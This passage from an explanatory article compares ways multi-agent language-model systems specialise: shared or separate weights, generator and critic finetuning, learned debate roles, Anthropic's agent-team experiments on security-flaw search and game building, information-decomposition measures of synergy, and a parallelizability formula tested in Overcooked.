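In mathematics the pattern is less clear. One agent reasons in words and the other writes a program to compute the answer. Both have to understand the problem, so the second can learn from the first one's examples. This may be why the small model scored 4.4 points higher on OlympiadBench with shared weights. The larger model's gains on AIME look bigger than they are, because each year's contest has only 30 problems, so seven points is about two problems.

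When a tester and a programmer share weights, one network can learn directly from the practice of both roles, whereas a human tester can't absorb a programmer's years of practice. Separate weights lose this advantage, but each network then has only one job to learn.

### Generators, critics and learned roles in debate

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on the copies' own outputs. Three copies were generators, which gave first answers, and three were critics, which read a summary of the other answers and wrote improved ones. The method treated the final majority vote as the correct answer, so it needed no answer key.

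Each generator learned from its own first answers that matched the vote. Each critic learned from its own debates that ended in agreement with the vote, including some where the first answer had been wrong. The three generators had the same job but diverged because each learned from different text.

The best control is a single model trained on the debates' answers, with copies of it then debating in the same way. These are the results on the MATH benchmark:

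| Model | Debate, untrained | Debate, one shared trained model | Debate, separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

Separate training added two to five points. Most of these differences are small compared with the standard errors of about two points, but separate training also scored higher in all eight comparisons on two easier sets of problems. When Subramaniam and colleagues left out the critics, separately trained generators scored slightly lower on MATH than the shared model with three of the four models, and six points lower with GPT-3.5. Variety among the generators was apparently not enough without critics trained to use it.

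The benefit of separate training grew when the process was repeated. Over five rounds, Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%, whereas a single model stopped improving after one round and then got worse. The single model's answers became more alike, while the separately trained models' answers stayed varied. The drawback is that a developer has to train, store and run several models.

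People chose the roles in both of these studies, whereas the agents in *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) develop theirs through training. Each agent in a debate begins with a random role, represented by a list of numbers, and training adjusts both the role and the agent's behaviour. One part of the training objective encourages the agents to behave differently from one another. Another part ties each agent to the team's success by requiring that a higher estimated value for one agent never lowers the estimate for the team.

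Li and colleagues report that the method improved cooperation on seven sets of mathematical problems. The second part of the objective is essential because agents can easily be different without being useful. The reward is a weak point because it measures how similar an agent's text is to the correct answer, and a solution that ends in 13 may be worded almost exactly like one that ends in 12.

Developers can also get specialists without training any. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) assigns existing models with different strengths to the roles, making a new assignment for each question.

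### Would a stronger general model do as well?

Training a specialist makes less sense if a better general model will soon do the same job without that training. Zhao and colleagues' results for two model sizes suggest that this can happen. On Plan-Path, an untrained team scored 10% with the 1.7B model and 71% with the 8B model, so using the larger model gave most of the improvement that training had given the smaller one. On all three sets of programming problems, the untrained 8B team beat the 1.7B team with role-specific training, scoring 28.0% against 24.0% on LiveCodeBench, for example.

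The small trained specialists still scored higher on Plan-Path, 97% to 71%. But a leading model of late 2026 would probably write a correct route-finding program on its first attempt, so training would add very little. Cursor likewise found that a general model planned better than a specialised one.

These results mostly concern the value of training itself. As the model grew, the extra benefit of separate weights over shared weights with the same training fell for code but rose slightly on Plan-Path and in mathematics. Two sizes of one small model are too few to support conclusions about models hundreds of times larger.

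Role-specific training could remain worthwhile where a job is narrow and frequent, since a small specialist model is cheaper to run. The tennis club's software company could also train a tester on its own conventions, which no general model would have been trained on. But the company would have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a new model, whereas it could reuse a written list of conventions unchanged.

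### Forty-five agents with the same instructions

Agents can also specialise while their weights stay fixed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents running on one model searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Every agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum to coordinate. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new.

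The 45 agents began to concentrate on particular kinds of search and built their own tools, although nobody had told them to specialise. Their weights were still identical, so they could differ only in what each had read and written. An agent that has spent hours on one kind of search has a context full of relevant results, and it can learn from forum posts what the others are already doing.

Anthropic compared this team with agents on the same model that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

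| | Team with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Findings per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | Assigned parts of the core code |

The team found almost 13 times as much as the independent agents, but this ratio is a poor measure of the value of specialising. The team used about four times as many tokens, so it found only about three times as much per token. Roughly half of its findings were also outside the core directories, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core directories, the team made about five findings per million tokens, which Anthropic describes as comparable to the independent agents' rate.

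Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because the team could also choose promising places to search, read one another's posts and check one another's work. A better test would give two teams the same forum, code and token budget, but regularly move one team's agents to a different kind of search so that they couldn't specialise. If practice made the agents much better, one might also expect them to find flaws faster over time. The team's rate stayed roughly constant, though the easier flaws may have run out and offset any improvement.

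Only 12 findings appeared on both lists, and Anthropic concludes that the methods largely complement each other. The team's list had 266 findings and included 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Much of the difference between the lists comes from where each group searched.

Specialisation through experience is easier to copy in agents than in humans. Anthropic points out that a developer can fork an agent at will, so one experienced tester could become two, each with the same context. Any agent can also run a tool that another has written. A developer may therefore want some agents to explore different methods for a while, then give the best tools and notes to all of them, though long notes take tokens to read.

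### Assigned and self-chosen roles

Anthropic also compared assigned roles with roles that agents chose themselves. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. In one prompt, the company told the agents only to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

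The prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for people. When every team fails, the comparison may not show whether one way of organising the work is better. Still, the experiment suggests that naming the departments of a game studio can't make up for abilities the model lacks, in this case a sense of what people enjoy playing.

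The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, the teams on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Teams on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Dividing the code is a simple form of specialisation that prevents conflicts without making any agent better at its part. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and completed most of their changes.

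### Whether the differences are complementary

Agents can differ in ways that don't help the team. Riedl (2025) studied this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a guessing game. Each agent in a group names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how large the group is. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

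Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 57. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, so they can't reach 57 by all guessing the same number. They have to divide the total unevenly, for example with seven agents guessing 6 and three guessing 5.

To measure whether agents complement one another, Riedl splits up the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next ones:

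*I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S*

*X₁* and *X₂* are the current guesses and *T* is the next pair. *U₁* and *U₂* are the information about *T* that only *X₁* or only *X₂* provides, *R* (redundancy) is information that either provides, and *S* (synergy) is information available only from both together. For example, if a hall light has a switch at each end and is on only when the switches are in different positions, you need to know the positions of both switches to tell anything about whether the light is on. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that a group's behaviour should count as emergent only if it contains synergy.

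Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. Agents in a third of the groups received only the rules, and those in another third also received personas. The rest received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Personas made the agents differ in stable ways, so that some consistently guessed higher than others. The added instruction increased these differences and also aligned the agents' behaviour more closely with the group's goal.

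But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both, which fits the idea that a team needs a common goal as well as different contributions. The evidence that the instruction improved results by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053). Riedl did not test whether a group beats a single agent. In a game without communication, a persona mainly gives identical agents a reason to guess differently. Raising the temperature also improved the odds of success in earlier trials, perhaps for a similar reason.

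### When identical agents should take different roles

In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) give a reason for specialised roles that doesn't depend on differences in ability. Agents should each do the whole job if they can work at the same time without getting in one another's way, but they may do better to divide the steps if they would have to wait for the same tool or squeeze through the same passage.

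Their formula adapts Amdahl's law. Let *fᵢ* be the share of the total time that step *i* takes, and *Bᵢ* the number of agents that can do it at once. Adding an *N*th agent speeds up that step by

*sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ)*

and the whole task by

*S = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)*

Suppose two cooks share one pot, and cooking takes 40% of the time needed to make soup. The second cook speeds up everything except the cooking, so the speedup is *S* = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/2), or about 1.4. With two pots, *S* is 2. The lower *S* is, the less the cooks gain by each making their own soup, and the more reason they have to specialise. The formula does not include how fast specialists would be or the time spent switching tasks and coordinating.

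Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the prediction in Overcooked, a cooking game, using pairs of small agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than language models. Across 3,200 different kitchens, agents specialised less when *S* was higher, with a moderate correlation of −0.49. A classifier based on *S* sorted the pairs into specialists and generalists with 74% accuracy, but always guessing "specialist" would have done as well, since 75% of the pairs were specialists.

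The second experiment was more convincing. It kept every kitchen the same size and varied the obstacles and the number of pots. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the accuracy rose to 91%, although only 58% of the pairs were specialists.

In a third experiment, agents specialised more as the number of possible situations in the game grew, even when the kitchen stayed the same size. They did so even where generalists would have been faster in theory, probably because a narrow job is easier to learn. Settling into roles is therefore not good evidence that the roles are efficient, and this may also apply to Anthropic's 45 agents.

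The formula suits copies of one model because it assumes that all agents are equally capable. If the tennis club has only one test server and every page needs a long session on it, the developer could have one agent do all the testing while the others write code. This reason for a separate tester disappears if each agent can start its own server.
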